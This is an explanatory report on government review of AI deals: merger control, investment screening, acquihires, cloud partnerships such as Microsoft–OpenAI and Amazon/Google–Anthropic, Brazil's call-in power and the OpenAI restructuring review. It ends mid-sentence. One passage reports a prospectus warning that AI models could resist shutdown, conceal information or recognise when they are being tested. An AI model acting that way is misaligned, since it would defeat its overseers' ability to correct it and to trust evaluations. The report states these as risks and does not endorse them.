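# Government review of AI investments and partnerships: published criteria or open discretion

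## What governments review when AI companies take investment or join forces

Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and elsewhere review many of the deals in which AI companies raise money, secure computing power, hire staff or buy one another. Competition authorities ask whether a deal would harm competition. Security officials ask whether it would give an investor something that endangers the country, and in some places a minister may intervene for wider reasons, such as protecting the news media. These reviewers can publish criteria in advance and apply them to every deal, or they can weigh whatever seems relevant in each case. This choice is difficult for AI deals because many of the largest are not acquisitions, and because the companies under review know things about the dangers of their products that governments would like to learn.

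### The kinds of deal

In the simplest case, a full purchase, one company acquires another and controls it afterwards. Google bought DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, in 2014 for a reported $500 million or more, and that team now builds Google's Gemini models. A minority investment buys part of a company, sometimes nearly half, but not control of it. In 2025 Meta took 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, and Scale's chief executive moved to a key post in Meta's AI laboratory, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups*.

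A technology licence gives a company the right to use another's models, code or designs without owning any part of the business that made them. An exclusive licence shuts rivals out, much as a purchase might, while a non-exclusive one leaves the owner free to sell the same technology to others. For this reason, *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields for companies planning such deals, rates non-exclusive licences as the lower risk under merger law.

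In an acquihire, the larger company usually hires a startup's key staff and pays for a licence to its technology, while the startup remains a separate company. Google reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence from Windsurf, which makes AI tools for programmers. It also hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers, but took no stake, according to National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector* describes what remains after such a deal as effectively a shell company, but that description is not always fair. Groq, a chip designer that lost its founder and senior engineers to Nvidia in a similar deal, has since been trying to raise $650 million to rebuild, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured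 its Groq deal* (2026).

AI partnerships are harder to describe because they combine several of these things. Usually, a cloud company, which rents out computing power from its data centres, buys equity in a developer (a company that trains advanced AI models), and the developer commits to spending much of the money on the cloud company's computing power.

### Inside the partnership contracts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce American competition law, has published the most detailed official account of what such contracts contain. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. It draws on documents that the FTC ordered five companies to hand over in January 2024, under a power to study a market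 without alleging wrongdoing. By the time of the report, according to public figures, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The staff blacked out a good deal and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a given term, so readers cannot always tell which partnership had it. The staff also took no view on whether anyone had broken the law.

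The cloud companies received equity or rights to profits, along with a share of the developers' revenue. The developers also committed to spend billions of dollars on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. FTC staff called this circular spending and noted that it may limit the investor's losses. One cloud company wrote internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

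Cloud companies had less visible forms of influence over the AI developers they partnered with. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.

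The partnerships also transferred know-how. At least one provided for an exchange of employees, and one company described such embedded staff as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft would have the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on.

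None of these terms makes the investor an owner, but enough of them together may give the investor much of what an owner would want. This is a problem for any reviewer whose law first requires them to determine who controls the company.

The contracts also keep changing. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models but kept a stake worth $135 billion and a 20% share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, subject to a cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusivity today*.

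Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google have grown, so an official who reviewed either partnership in 2023 would have seen a rather different deal. The company's October 2026 filing for a share listing shows that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting shares are primarily strategic business partners. Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic's products, and 47% of its 2025 sales went through them, as Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus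 lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported.

### The systems of review

Four bodies of law can apply to these arrangements, and a single deal may fall under more than one. The table gives their main features, using mostly American and British examples.

| System | Question asked | Who decides | Is filing compulsory? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Would the deal harm competition? | A competition authority; in the US, a court if the agency sues to block the deal | US and EU: yes, above set thresholds. UK: no, but the authority can open a case itself | A ban, the sale of part of a business, or promises such as licensing technology to rivals |
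| Inbound investment screening | Would the investment, usually a foreign one, harm national security? | UK: a minister. US: a committee of government departments, with the president alone able to block | For some sectors or investors; officials can call in others | Conditions on access, information or governance; a ban; an order to undo the deal |
| Outbound investment controls | Would money or expertise going abroad strengthen a rival state in a sensitive technology? | US: the Treasury | Yes, for listed technologies; some deals are illegal outright | Fines, or an order to sell the investment |
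| Public-interest powers | Would the deal harm some other public aim, such as a varied news media? | Usually a minister | Usually no separate filing; the minister steps in | Conditions or a ban |

Merger control is the oldest of the four and has the most developed tests. In the US, the Clayton Act prohibits purchases of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies a similar standard in two stages. News Anyway's *CMA seeks views on MARI Overture's planned acquisition of ATG Entertainment* (2026) summarises them. In phase 1, the CMA asks whether there is a realistic prospect that the deal will substantially lessen competition. If so, and the companies offer no adequate remedy, the case normally goes to phase 2, where an inquiry group asks whether that harm is more likely than not.

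Reviews often end with conditions, which are promises or restrictions that an authority attaches to its approval. Freshfields cites the computer maker HPE's purchase of Juniper Networks, where the US Justice Department accepted HPE's commitment to auction a licence to Juniper's AI source code.

Investment screening can cover deals other than takeovers, including licences. In 2026 the British government reviewed a licence to patent applications and know-how from the University of Birmingham, on a method for making advanced semiconductors. Although the recipient, Lace Lithography, came from Norway, a friendly country, the government required notification of certain uses of the licence, according to Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026). In the EU, national governments make the final decisions within a common framework, and a revised version applies from 17 January 2028, according to National Law Review's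 *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026).

A public-interest test is a legal test that lets reviewers weigh aims beyond competition. Powers based on it can affect a deal even if they are never formally used. When Paramount proposed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the UK's culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, announced in June 2026 that she was minded to intervene. According to Mondaq, the CMA then cleared the deal without conditions, but Nandy dropped the idea of intervening only after the companies had given legally binding commitments, including to keep commissioning British children's programmes and to keep Channel 5 as a public service broadcaster.

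### What a government can publish and what it can leave open

Published criteria are tests, factors or thresholds that a reviewing body announces in advance and applies to every deal. Open-ended discretion is the power to approve, condition or block a deal on any ground the decision-maker thinks relevant. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and publishing a test does not by itself determine where. For example, "substantially lessen competition" is a published test, but a company that had read only those words would know very little about its chances. Guidelines and past decisions provide most of the detail needed to apply the test.

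It also matters which parts of a review the published rules cover. A government can set firm rules for which deals it reviews, how it judges them or what procedure it follows, and keep discretion over the rest.

*Coverage* is the set of deals that governments review. The simplest way to define it is a notification threshold, which requires companies to report a deal before closing it if the deal exceeds a set size or level of control, or falls in a certain sector. The main US size threshold is $133.9 million. Many deals fall outside these thresholds. An earlier FTC study, which the partnership report cites, counted 616 deals between 2010 and 2019 that five large technology companies did not have to report.

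Officials can usually review some deals that fall below the notification thresholds. American agencies may investigate and challenge unreported deals, according to Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry*. France raised its thresholds in September 2026, exempting an estimated 20 to 30% of the deals that companies previously had to notify. Yet several EU countries have call-in powers, which let officials review a particular deal below the threshold, according to Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026). Freshfields concludes that companies can no longer judge their exposure to review from thresholds alone. The firm has some interest in saying so because it sells advice on the subject, but the powers it lists do exist.

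Whether a government can review a deal can also depend on a judgement about influence. The lowest level of control reviewable under UK merger law is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy without controlling it, which has no fixed percentage threshold. The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI depended on such judgements.

*Substance* means what counts against a deal. Under competition law, only harm to competition counts, however broadly officials read that phrase. A public-interest regime may let the government add new grounds. In the Paramount case, Nandy was willing to add one covering streaming services after the deal had been proposed.

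*Process* covers what the companies must file, how long each stage lasts and who signs the decision. The UK's phase 2 has a statutory deadline of 24 weeks. Phase 1 took 29 working days on average in Mondaq's latest figures, but the talks before the formal review begins took 57 in 2025/26.

The UK's national-security screening rules list the sectors in which companies must file and set time limits for decisions, but the statute doesn't define "national security". A company can therefore know that it must file and roughly when it will get a decision, yet have little idea what would lead the government to block the deal. Anyone who claims that published criteria make reviews predictable needs to specify whether the government has published its filing requirements, its time limits or its grounds for blocking a deal.

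### Safety-relevant information

Safety-relevant information is what a developer knows about its models' dangerous abilities, failures, incidents and safeguards. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's prospectus includes some of this information. The prospectus warns that models could try to resist shutdown or conceal information, and that a model's potential to recognize when it is being tested is a "significant limitation" on judging its safety. Securities law gives companies reason to disclose such risks because people buying their shares are entitled to know them.

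In most deal reviews, governments do not ask for information about model safety. The FTC's orders to the five companies covered the agreements and the reasons for them, their practical effects (including decisions about product releases), their impact on competition, competition for inputs such as computing power, and whatever the companies had told other governments. Model safety was not a listed subject, but the FTC could have received some information about it indirectly. It also asked what the partners discussed at their regular meetings, and a company spokesperson had said that meetings between Microsoft and OpenAI would strengthen their joint work on safety and security.

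This gap follows from the legal tests. Evidence that a model gives good advice on making weapons does little to help an official show that a deal would lessen competition. Authorities also cannot add questions freely. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down an expanded American merger filing form, holding that the FTC had exceeded its powers and had not adequately justified the new requirements. National-security screening comes closer to assessing model safety, because a model's ability to break into computer networks could well matter when a foreign investor wants access to it. But officials still ask what that investor might do with the technology, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe.

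The connection between deals and safety is mostly indirect. A developer that needs a government's approval for an investment may wonder how that government will use any information the developer volunteers about its models. The answer may depend on how much freedom officials have in judging the deal.

### Three positions

Supporters of published criteria want governments to announce the tests for AI deals in advance and apply them to everyone, so that companies can plan and outsiders can check the decisions. Supporters of open discretion want officials to be free to act on any ground that seems relevant, because AI and its deals change faster than governments can update criteria. Others would publish criteria for ordinary deals and add a reserve power to review deals outside those criteria that raise serious concerns nobody foresaw.

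## The case for published criteria

A cloud company that wants a stake in an AI developer has to settle the price, the computing contract and any board rights before a government reviews the deal. If the government has published its criteria, the company's lawyers can check the planned terms against them. The company can then drop a troublesome term, such as a say over when the developer releases its models, or walk away before it has spent much. If officials may act on any ground they think relevant, the lawyers have to guess the views of whoever is in office when the deal is reviewed.

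Supporters of published criteria expect them to make officials treat similar companies alike, to give courts a standard to check decisions against, and to make it harder for officials to trade approval for favours. Some would add that a developer may speak more freely about its models' dangers if it knows what officials can count against it.

### Who wants what published

Competition lawyers have argued for published criteria for years, mostly in public-interest tests. Mellott and Ciric (2020), in *Public Interest in Merger Control*, surveyed 39 merger regimes that give some role to aims beyond competition. Many let the government intervene in the general public interest without defining it. In six jurisdictions, including Ireland, New Zealand and Poland, aims beyond competition had driven some decisions without a clear basis in law. Mellott and Ciric want governments to intervene only in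 exceptional deals, publish the factors they consider, and give companies a right of appeal. Both worked at the law firm Freshfields, so they had a professional interest in certainty.

Kokkoris (2023), in *Public Interest and Non-Price Considerations in Merger Control*, would take most of these aims out of merger control. Competition authorities would judge a deal's effects on the market, including price, quality and innovation, and other agencies would deal with security or media variety under separate laws. Where officials keep extra discretion, Kokkoris wants clear guidance on the grounds for using it. Under this scheme, a competition authority could consider whether an AI partnership would slow the development of better models, but another body would have to assess whether the models were dangerous.

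More recent critics of unwritten American AI policy have complained about the release of models rather than deals. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) after the government had restricted new models from two developers. He argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. On this view, the government lacks a written list of the safety standards that would satisfy officials. Ball also pointed out, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted, that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, so each week of delay is expensive.

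Critics outside the free-market institutes make the same complaint. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, notes that the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in August 2026 but declined to publish it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* treats the policy as part of a wider habit of governing by broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rule-making. These writers would disagree about how strict the rules should be, but they all object to rules that companies and the public cannot read.

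### Equal treatment, courts and favours

Suppose two cloud companies each ask to buy 14% of a developer on similar terms, and officials approve only one of them. If a published criterion treats stakes below 15% as harmless, the rejected company can point to it, and the officials have to explain the difference. With open discretion, officials can usually find some difference between the deals afterwards, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it was the real reason. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described how, without clear rules, AI companies in Washington can end up navigating personalities and politics as much as policy.

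Published criteria make decisions easier for courts to review. A judge can check whether an official applied a published test correctly without having to decide whether the deal was good for the country. If officials can consider whatever they think relevant, the judge has much less to check.

European merger law shows how even a short list of criteria can help. As Kokkoris explains, when the European Commission reviews a large merger, national governments may still act to protect a few recognised interests, such as media plurality and the soundness of banks. The Commission must first examine any measure meant to protect another interest, and all measures must be necessary and proportionate. Some governments have pushed against these limits. Spain, for example, imposed conditions on the German company E.ON's bid for the energy company Endesa, even though the Commission had already cleared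 the bid unconditionally on competition grounds. Because of the list, Spain had to defend its conditions as protection for a legitimate interest.

The worry about favours covers both corruption and ordinary bargaining for concessions. Mellott and Ciric warn against using public-interest reviews to extract small local benefits from a global deal, such as a promise to keep jobs or buy from local suppliers for a short time. A minister with open-ended discretion can ask for almost anything, and a company in a hurry will often agree. If the published grounds do not include local purchasing, the company has a basis for refusing.

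In *The Rule of Law Versus the Rule of Lobbyists*, Alford (2025) alleged that well-connected lobbyists had gone over the heads of the Justice Department's competition officials to secure a settlement over HPE's purchase of Juniper Networks. Alford had been the second-ranking official in the department's Antitrust Division until the department dismissed him. He argued that the rule of law gives companies predictability, and said he had heard lawyers call the new political uncertainty harder to deal with than the hostile but predictable Biden administration.

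According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ 'Perverted Justice' in HPE Deal, Dismissed Official Says*, a Justice Department spokesperson called Alford's remarks delusional and said the settlement was based on the merits, including national-security concerns that intelligence agencies had raised. Alford gave few details and said he was limited in what he could reveal, so his speech alone cannot establish what happened.

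The episode gives only limited support to the case for published criteria. American merger law already had a published test, and that didn't prevent the alleged lobbying. But the department's defence relied partly on national security, which is not part of the competition test and can hardly be assessed by outsiders. A 1974 law requires a federal judge to review such settlements, but the test is whether the settlement is in the public interest, which is also a broad standard. Published criteria probably restrain favours only if officials must also justify their decisions by those criteria.

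### Rules, standards and the number of deals

Besides these fairness arguments, there is an economic case for published criteria, which depends on how many deals a government reviews. The usual starting point is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of how precisely lawmakers should settle the law in advance. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, as in "no cloud company may own more than 15% of a developer". With a standard, such as "no deal may harm the public interest", they leave much of the content for officials or judges to settle afterwards.

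Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A rule can be one line or a hundred pages long, but its drafters decide in advance what it requires. A government can therefore publish a standard, as it does with "substantially lessen competition".

Rules typically take more work to create because the drafters have to investigate situations in advance, including some that will never arise. Standards take more work to use because each company has to interpret the standard for its own plans, and then an official has to interpret it again to make the decision. Rules are therefore much more useful when many similar deals come up, since the government drafts them once and saves work on every review. If only a few come up, most of the drafting effort is wasted.

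In an example with invented numbers, criteria cost 20 units to write and 0.5 to apply in each review, while discretion costs 2 to set up and 2 per review. Criteria cost 18 more at the start but save 1.5 per review, so the two methods break even at 18 ÷ 1.5 = 12 deals, and criteria cost less beyond that.

Published criteria may also fit some deals badly, blocking good ones or letting bad ones through. If these mistakes cost 0.6 more per review than the mistakes officials would make with discretion, the saving falls to 0.9 per review and the break-even point rises to 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 deals.

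| Deals reviewed | Criteria that fit well | Criteria that fit badly | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 26.6 | 14 |
| 12 | 26 | 33.2 | 26 |
| 20 | 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 40 | 40 | 64 | 82 |

If AI changes so much that the government has to redraft its criteria from scratch, it pays another 20 and has to recover that sum before the next redraft. This takes slightly more deals than the first time, because a government using discretion pays its set-up cost of 2 only once. Rounded up, the second version needs 14 deals (20 ÷ 1.5) if it fits well and 23 deals (20 ÷ 0.9) if it fits badly. An authority that reviews ten AI deals a year would therefore need more than two years to recover the cost of badly fitting criteria. If it had to redraft such criteria every year, it would spend 20 each time to save 9.

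The FTC counted 616 unreported technology deals, or about 60 a year, though not all of them involved AI. Large partnerships between cloud companies and leading developers are much rarer, and the FTC's staff report covered only three. Kaplow's reasoning therefore supports detailed criteria more strongly for routine purchases and hires than for the biggest partnerships, which worry people most.

Counting only reviews, however, understates the benefit. Companies also consult the criteria about deals that they later change or abandon, and each consultation takes less work when the criteria are published. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out how it applies to them. This helps a government if its criteria are good, but if they are bad, companies will shape their deals to fit the mistakes.

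### Structural bans

The strictest published criteria forbid some types of business combination entirely. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the AI industry as layers: chips, cloud computing, foundation models (large models that other companies can build on) and applications. A company that operates in two layers can favour its own business over rivals that depend on it. For instance, a cloud provider might charge its affiliated developer less for computing power than it charges other developers.

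A structural ban, which its supporters usually call structural separation, keeps companies out of neighbouring layers so that they have no opportunity to favour their own businesses there. *It's Time for the Government to Regulate AI. Here's How* compares this to the rules for American banks, which have long been barred from running commercial businesses because they might use their power over money to favour those businesses. The AI equivalent could be barring cloud providers from competing in foundation models.

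Others discuss the idea as a way to regulate cloud computing. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, wrote the report *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025). The group published Ramzanali's summary, *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*, which lists structural separation first among tools that governments have used on utilities. *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, from the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, would require the dominant technology companies to divest their cloud businesses, which would then operate independently.

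Once a ban is in force, officials need almost no case-by-case judgement to apply it. They have to establish only whether the buyer rents out computing power and whether the other company builds foundation models, without predicting prices or guessing how the investor will use its influence.

Narechania and Sitaraman think this is a great advantage over ordinary competition law, under which American authorities usually have to bring a separate case against each company, often after the damage is done. Their example is predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost to drive out a rival. A plaintiff has to show that the company was likely to recoup its losses later, and by the time a court agrees, the rival may be out of business. Private lawsuits may not solve the problem either, since a developer will hesitate to sue its cloud provider.

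The government makes the difficult judgements when it drafts the ban. In Narechania and Sitaraman's fully separated chip market, chip makers do not own, operate or hold investments in the higher layers. An equally broad ban on cloud providers in foundation models would outlaw Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. A ban only on operating a model business would allow those stakes but force Google to choose between its cloud and Gemini. Both versions are simple to apply, but they would produce very different industries.

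Bans can also stop useful deals, because partnerships have given developers money and computing power they might not have found elsewhere. In the illustrative example, suppose a ban costs 20 to write and only 0.1 per review to apply, but stops enough good deals to add 1.5 per review in errors. It then saves just 0.4 per review compared with discretion and breaks even at 45 deals. The low cost of applying a ban therefore matters less than whether nearly all the deals it forbids are harmful.

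Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge uncertainty about some parts of the stack. They would not separate chips from cloud computing for now, because designing the two together may bring technical benefits. They suggest milder rules there, such as requiring companies to treat customers equally or make their services work together. Free-market writers object more broadly. An article in Discourse Magazine opposed limits on cloud providers' growth and innovation, and favoured policies that encourage investment and keep costs low. Someone who holds that view can still want clear criteria for reviewing deals, including criteria that let most of them through quickly.

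### Can criteria keep up with AI?

The main objection to published criteria is that AI changes faster than governments can write them. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that critics should look at the industry's structure rather than its models, which change more quickly. They argue that the structure changes slowly because the enormous cost of chips, data centres and training keeps the number of competitors small. They also point to the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments at first know too little about a technology to regulate it well, but by the time they know enough, the industry is powerful enough to resist.

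A more modest reply is that criteria can be set to expire and be revised on a schedule. A government might publish thresholds for two years and require officials to renew, amend or drop each one before it expires. Regular amendments should cost less than starting again. If an amendment cost 5 units in the illustrative example, the savings from even badly fitting criteria would cover it after six deals.

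Drafters can also choose measures that are slow to become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. A criterion for deals could likewise depend on a developer's annual research spending, which is likely to stay meaningful for longer than a measure of its current model's abilities.

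This reply is stronger on which companies to cover than on the terms of their contracts. Between the FTC's 2025 report and October 2026, Google's investment in Anthropic grew about ninefold and Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models. Criteria written around the partnerships of early 2025 could have been badly out of date before a two-year revision was due. Until then, officials would have had to apply criteria they knew to be wrong or depart from them, and departing from them would have lost much of the predictability that justified publishing them.

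Expiry dates make it harder to predict which criteria will apply to a deal in later years. Anthropic's computing commitments to Google and Amazon run well into the 2030s, so two-year criteria would expire several times during either contract. A government could promise to judge each deal by the criteria in force when the companies signed it. But partners keep amending these contracts, and someone would have to decide when an amendment counts as a new deal.

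Somebody also has to carry out the revision on time. If the criteria are in a statute, Congress has to revise them, and Axios reported in June 2026 that Congress was frozen on AI as the midterm elections approached. If the criteria expired in such a year, officials would have either unguided discretion or no power at all, depending on how the law was written. An agency can amend its own rules without Congress, but it may lose in court, as the FTC did over its expanded merger form. Guidelines are easier to change because they bind officials less tightly, but companies can rely on them less for the same reason.

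The Collingridge dilemma is also a problem for scheduled revisions. If industries gain political power as they grow, AI companies will have more influence at each revision and another opportunity to weaken the criteria. A government could avoid this by making its criteria permanent, but then it could not answer the complaint that they will go out of date.

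## The case for open-ended discretion

Supporters of open-ended discretion doubt that any schedule of revisions could keep published criteria current, because nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI deal might do harm. They expect companies to design deals that fall just outside any published list, and rival states to study the list for signs of what the government fears and knows. Officials with open-ended discretion can also negotiate conditions suited to each company, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did with OpenAI in 2025.

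### Harms that nobody listed

Officials with open discretion can act on a new danger as soon as they learn of it. If they have to work from a closed list of criteria, they must wait for an amendment, and the deal may go through first. Someone drafting criteria for AI deals in 2022 would probably have thought of higher prices for computing power and of technology leaking to a hostile state. They would have been less likely to think of deaths linked to chatbots, which by 2025 worried the officials reviewing OpenAI's structure.

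A related argument is that the science of AI safety is too young for fixed tests. A Semafor columnist made this argument about the Trump administration's unpublished framework for reviewing new models, comparing AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of research and regulation to become safe. Researchers still don't know exactly how large language models work or whether anyone can fully control them, so on this view the government has no proper test to publish yet. Officials probably have even less research to go on when judging whether an investor's board seat will make a developer less careful.

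Scientific ignorance about AI is a good argument against fixed numbers, such as a test score above which no foreign company may invest. It is a much weaker argument against publishing general factors, since a list can include "any other serious danger to the public". If nobody can write a sound test for a dangerous deal, officials may not recognise such a deal either. Discretion helps most when the missing facts will emerge in the particular case, such as the terms of a contract or the identity of an investor, and less when they are about how AI models behave.

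The columnist also reported the critics' reply that governments do not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods. The comparison with aircraft partly supports the critics, because engineers can learn from other people's crashes only if someone tells them what went wrong.

### Boundaries that companies can see

In *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, Vaithyanathan (2026) counted eight AI deals that competition authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed since late 2023. Nearly all fell outside merger law, which mostly tests for control rather than for the mix of terms found in AI partnerships. Vaithyanathan asks whether a test with a "known, precisely defined boundary" can restrain deals that companies design to avoid it. Companies have a clear incentive to design deals this way, but how often they do so is a separate question.

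Brazil has a power meant to deal with this problem. Companies there must notify the competition authority, the Administrative Council for Economic Defense (CADE), of a deal if one side has turnover in Brazil of at least 750 million reais and the other at least 75 million. This rule covers only the types of deal listed in the law. Under Article 88(7) of the 2011 competition law, CADE may demand a filing for a deal that does not meet these tests, up to a year after the companies complete it.

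In *O controle de concentrações em plataformas digitais*, Renzetti and Costa (2023) trace the provision to a 2005 bill. At the time, CADE was clearing roughly nine in ten deals without conditions, and lawmakers wanted it to review fewer harmless ones. Ciro Gomes, the congressman who reported on the bill, called the power a safeguard that made higher thresholds acceptable, because small companies can still dominate a local market. Renzetti and Costa conclude that the provision's main purpose was to deny a safe harbour to deals below the thresholds.

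CADE has used the power sparingly. In a 2020 decision, a commissioner counted the case as only the fourth use among about 3,034 deals reviewed under the law. CADE's officials have called it an absolutely exceptional measure, and in 2023 a commissioner said using it required a plausible risk to competition.

The power was tested on an AI deal in which Microsoft licensed the startup Inflection's technology and hired almost all of its staff in 2024. CADE opened an inquiry that August, after Britain's competition authority published information about the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert. The companies' turnover in Brazil was too low to require a filing, but on 13 May 2026 CADE's tribunal voted unanimously to demand one within 30 days, according to CADE's *Ata da 265ª Sessão Ordinária de Julgamento* (2026). The commissioner in charge, José Levi, reasoned that an AI startup's main assets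 are often its intellectual property and its people, so the deal followed the economic logic of an ordinary acquisition.

*Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification* (Baumert, 2026) reports that CADE cleared the deal without restrictions in July after finding it unlikely to harm competition. The process took about 23 months and changed nothing in the deal, which the British authority had already cleared on its merits. The one-year limit gave the companies less certainty than it appears to offer, because CADE opened its inquiry within the year but ordered them to file long afterwards.

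Companies planning similar deals learned little about when CADE will use the power. On the same day, the tribunal dismissed a case about a deal between Google and Character.AI that had also combined a technology licence with the hiring of specialists. According to CADE, the deal had features that justified a review, but the tribunal also weighed the time that had passed, legal certainty, whether a late review would be proportionate and useful, and what else officials could do. International Center for Law & Economics' *Brazil Catches the Acqui-Hire Wave* argues that CADE still lacks clear, predictable criteria for using the power. That seems fair, since a lawyer would have trouble advising the next client from these two decisions.

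In September 2026 the tribunal also dismissed its inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. According to Gazeta's *Cade arquiva investigação sobre parceria Amazon-Anthropic para IA generativa*, Levi found that the arrangement had moved steadily closer to a joint venture without yet becoming one, and left CADE free to review the arrangement again if it changed. Levi also cited Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, and another commissioner mentioned a call by Anthropic's chief executive for slower AI development. Neither seems to have affected the result, but a company preparing its case would have been unlikely to expect either.

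Article 88(7) gives CADE discretion over which deals to review, but CADE must still judge each deal by whether it harms competition. Brazil's experience therefore supports flexible coverage much better than it supports open-ended grounds for deciding cases.

The power also works only if CADE hears about a deal. It learned of Microsoft's deal with Inflection from the British authority, of some earlier deals from complaints, and of one from a company's own website. If companies cannot tell which deals CADE would review, some may try to avoid attention. And as Vaithyanathan concedes, a test broad enough to catch scattered influence would also catch ordinary investment.

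### What secrecy can justify

The Semafor columnist gave another reason for keeping the American framework private. Early access to new models lets the government learn what they can do, including in offensive hacking, before others do, and a government would want to keep that knowledge to itself.

The same reasoning applies to investment screening. Suppose a government announced that it would block any investor who might gain access to a model able to break into a certain make of power-station controller. Rival states would learn that the controller was vulnerable and that the government knew it. They could also study the criteria to find which kinds of investor received the least scrutiny, and invest through them.

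These are good reasons to withhold facts, but they don't justify hiding the general factors. A government can say that it considers whether an investor could copy a developer's models, and it can do so without revealing what any of those models can do. Hostile intelligence services will already have guessed that it considers this. Britain and the United States already reveal their broad concerns in the lists of sectors and technologies that their investment rules cover. In a particular case, officials can keep the intelligence secret and still tell the company which published factor it bears on.

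A government may well be right to keep precise security thresholds private, such as a level of hacking ability above which it refuses all foreign investment in a developer. Its published security criteria will then be rather vague, and will help companies predict its decisions less than published competition criteria would.

The secrecy argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument that the science is still young. The columnist wrote that the government was not hiding the ball because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". If so, publishing the framework would reveal very little.

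### The review of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. It later set up a commercial business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to hand that business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and have the nonprofit turn to charity work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who included a former OpenAI employee, says the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company under this plan than any other minority shareholder.

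OpenAI's reorganisation settled what investors would own and how much say they would have, though it wasn't a merger. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the new company. The officials with power over the reorganisation were the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based.

Both attorneys general relied on charity law. Delaware's represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. California's supervises charities, including those incorporated in other states, to protect their assets and make sure they follow their founding documents. Either could have opposed the plan in court. Because OpenAI's mission is so broad, these powers let the officials ask about almost anything the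 company did with its models.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review of OpenAI in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control. During the review, both officials wrote to the company about deaths linked to chatbots. They told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this requirement, according to Value The Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. They could add chatbot safety to the review without a new law or amended criteria. California's final agreement commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

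The reviews ended in late October 2025. Jennings issued a formal statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in return. The most important concern safety:

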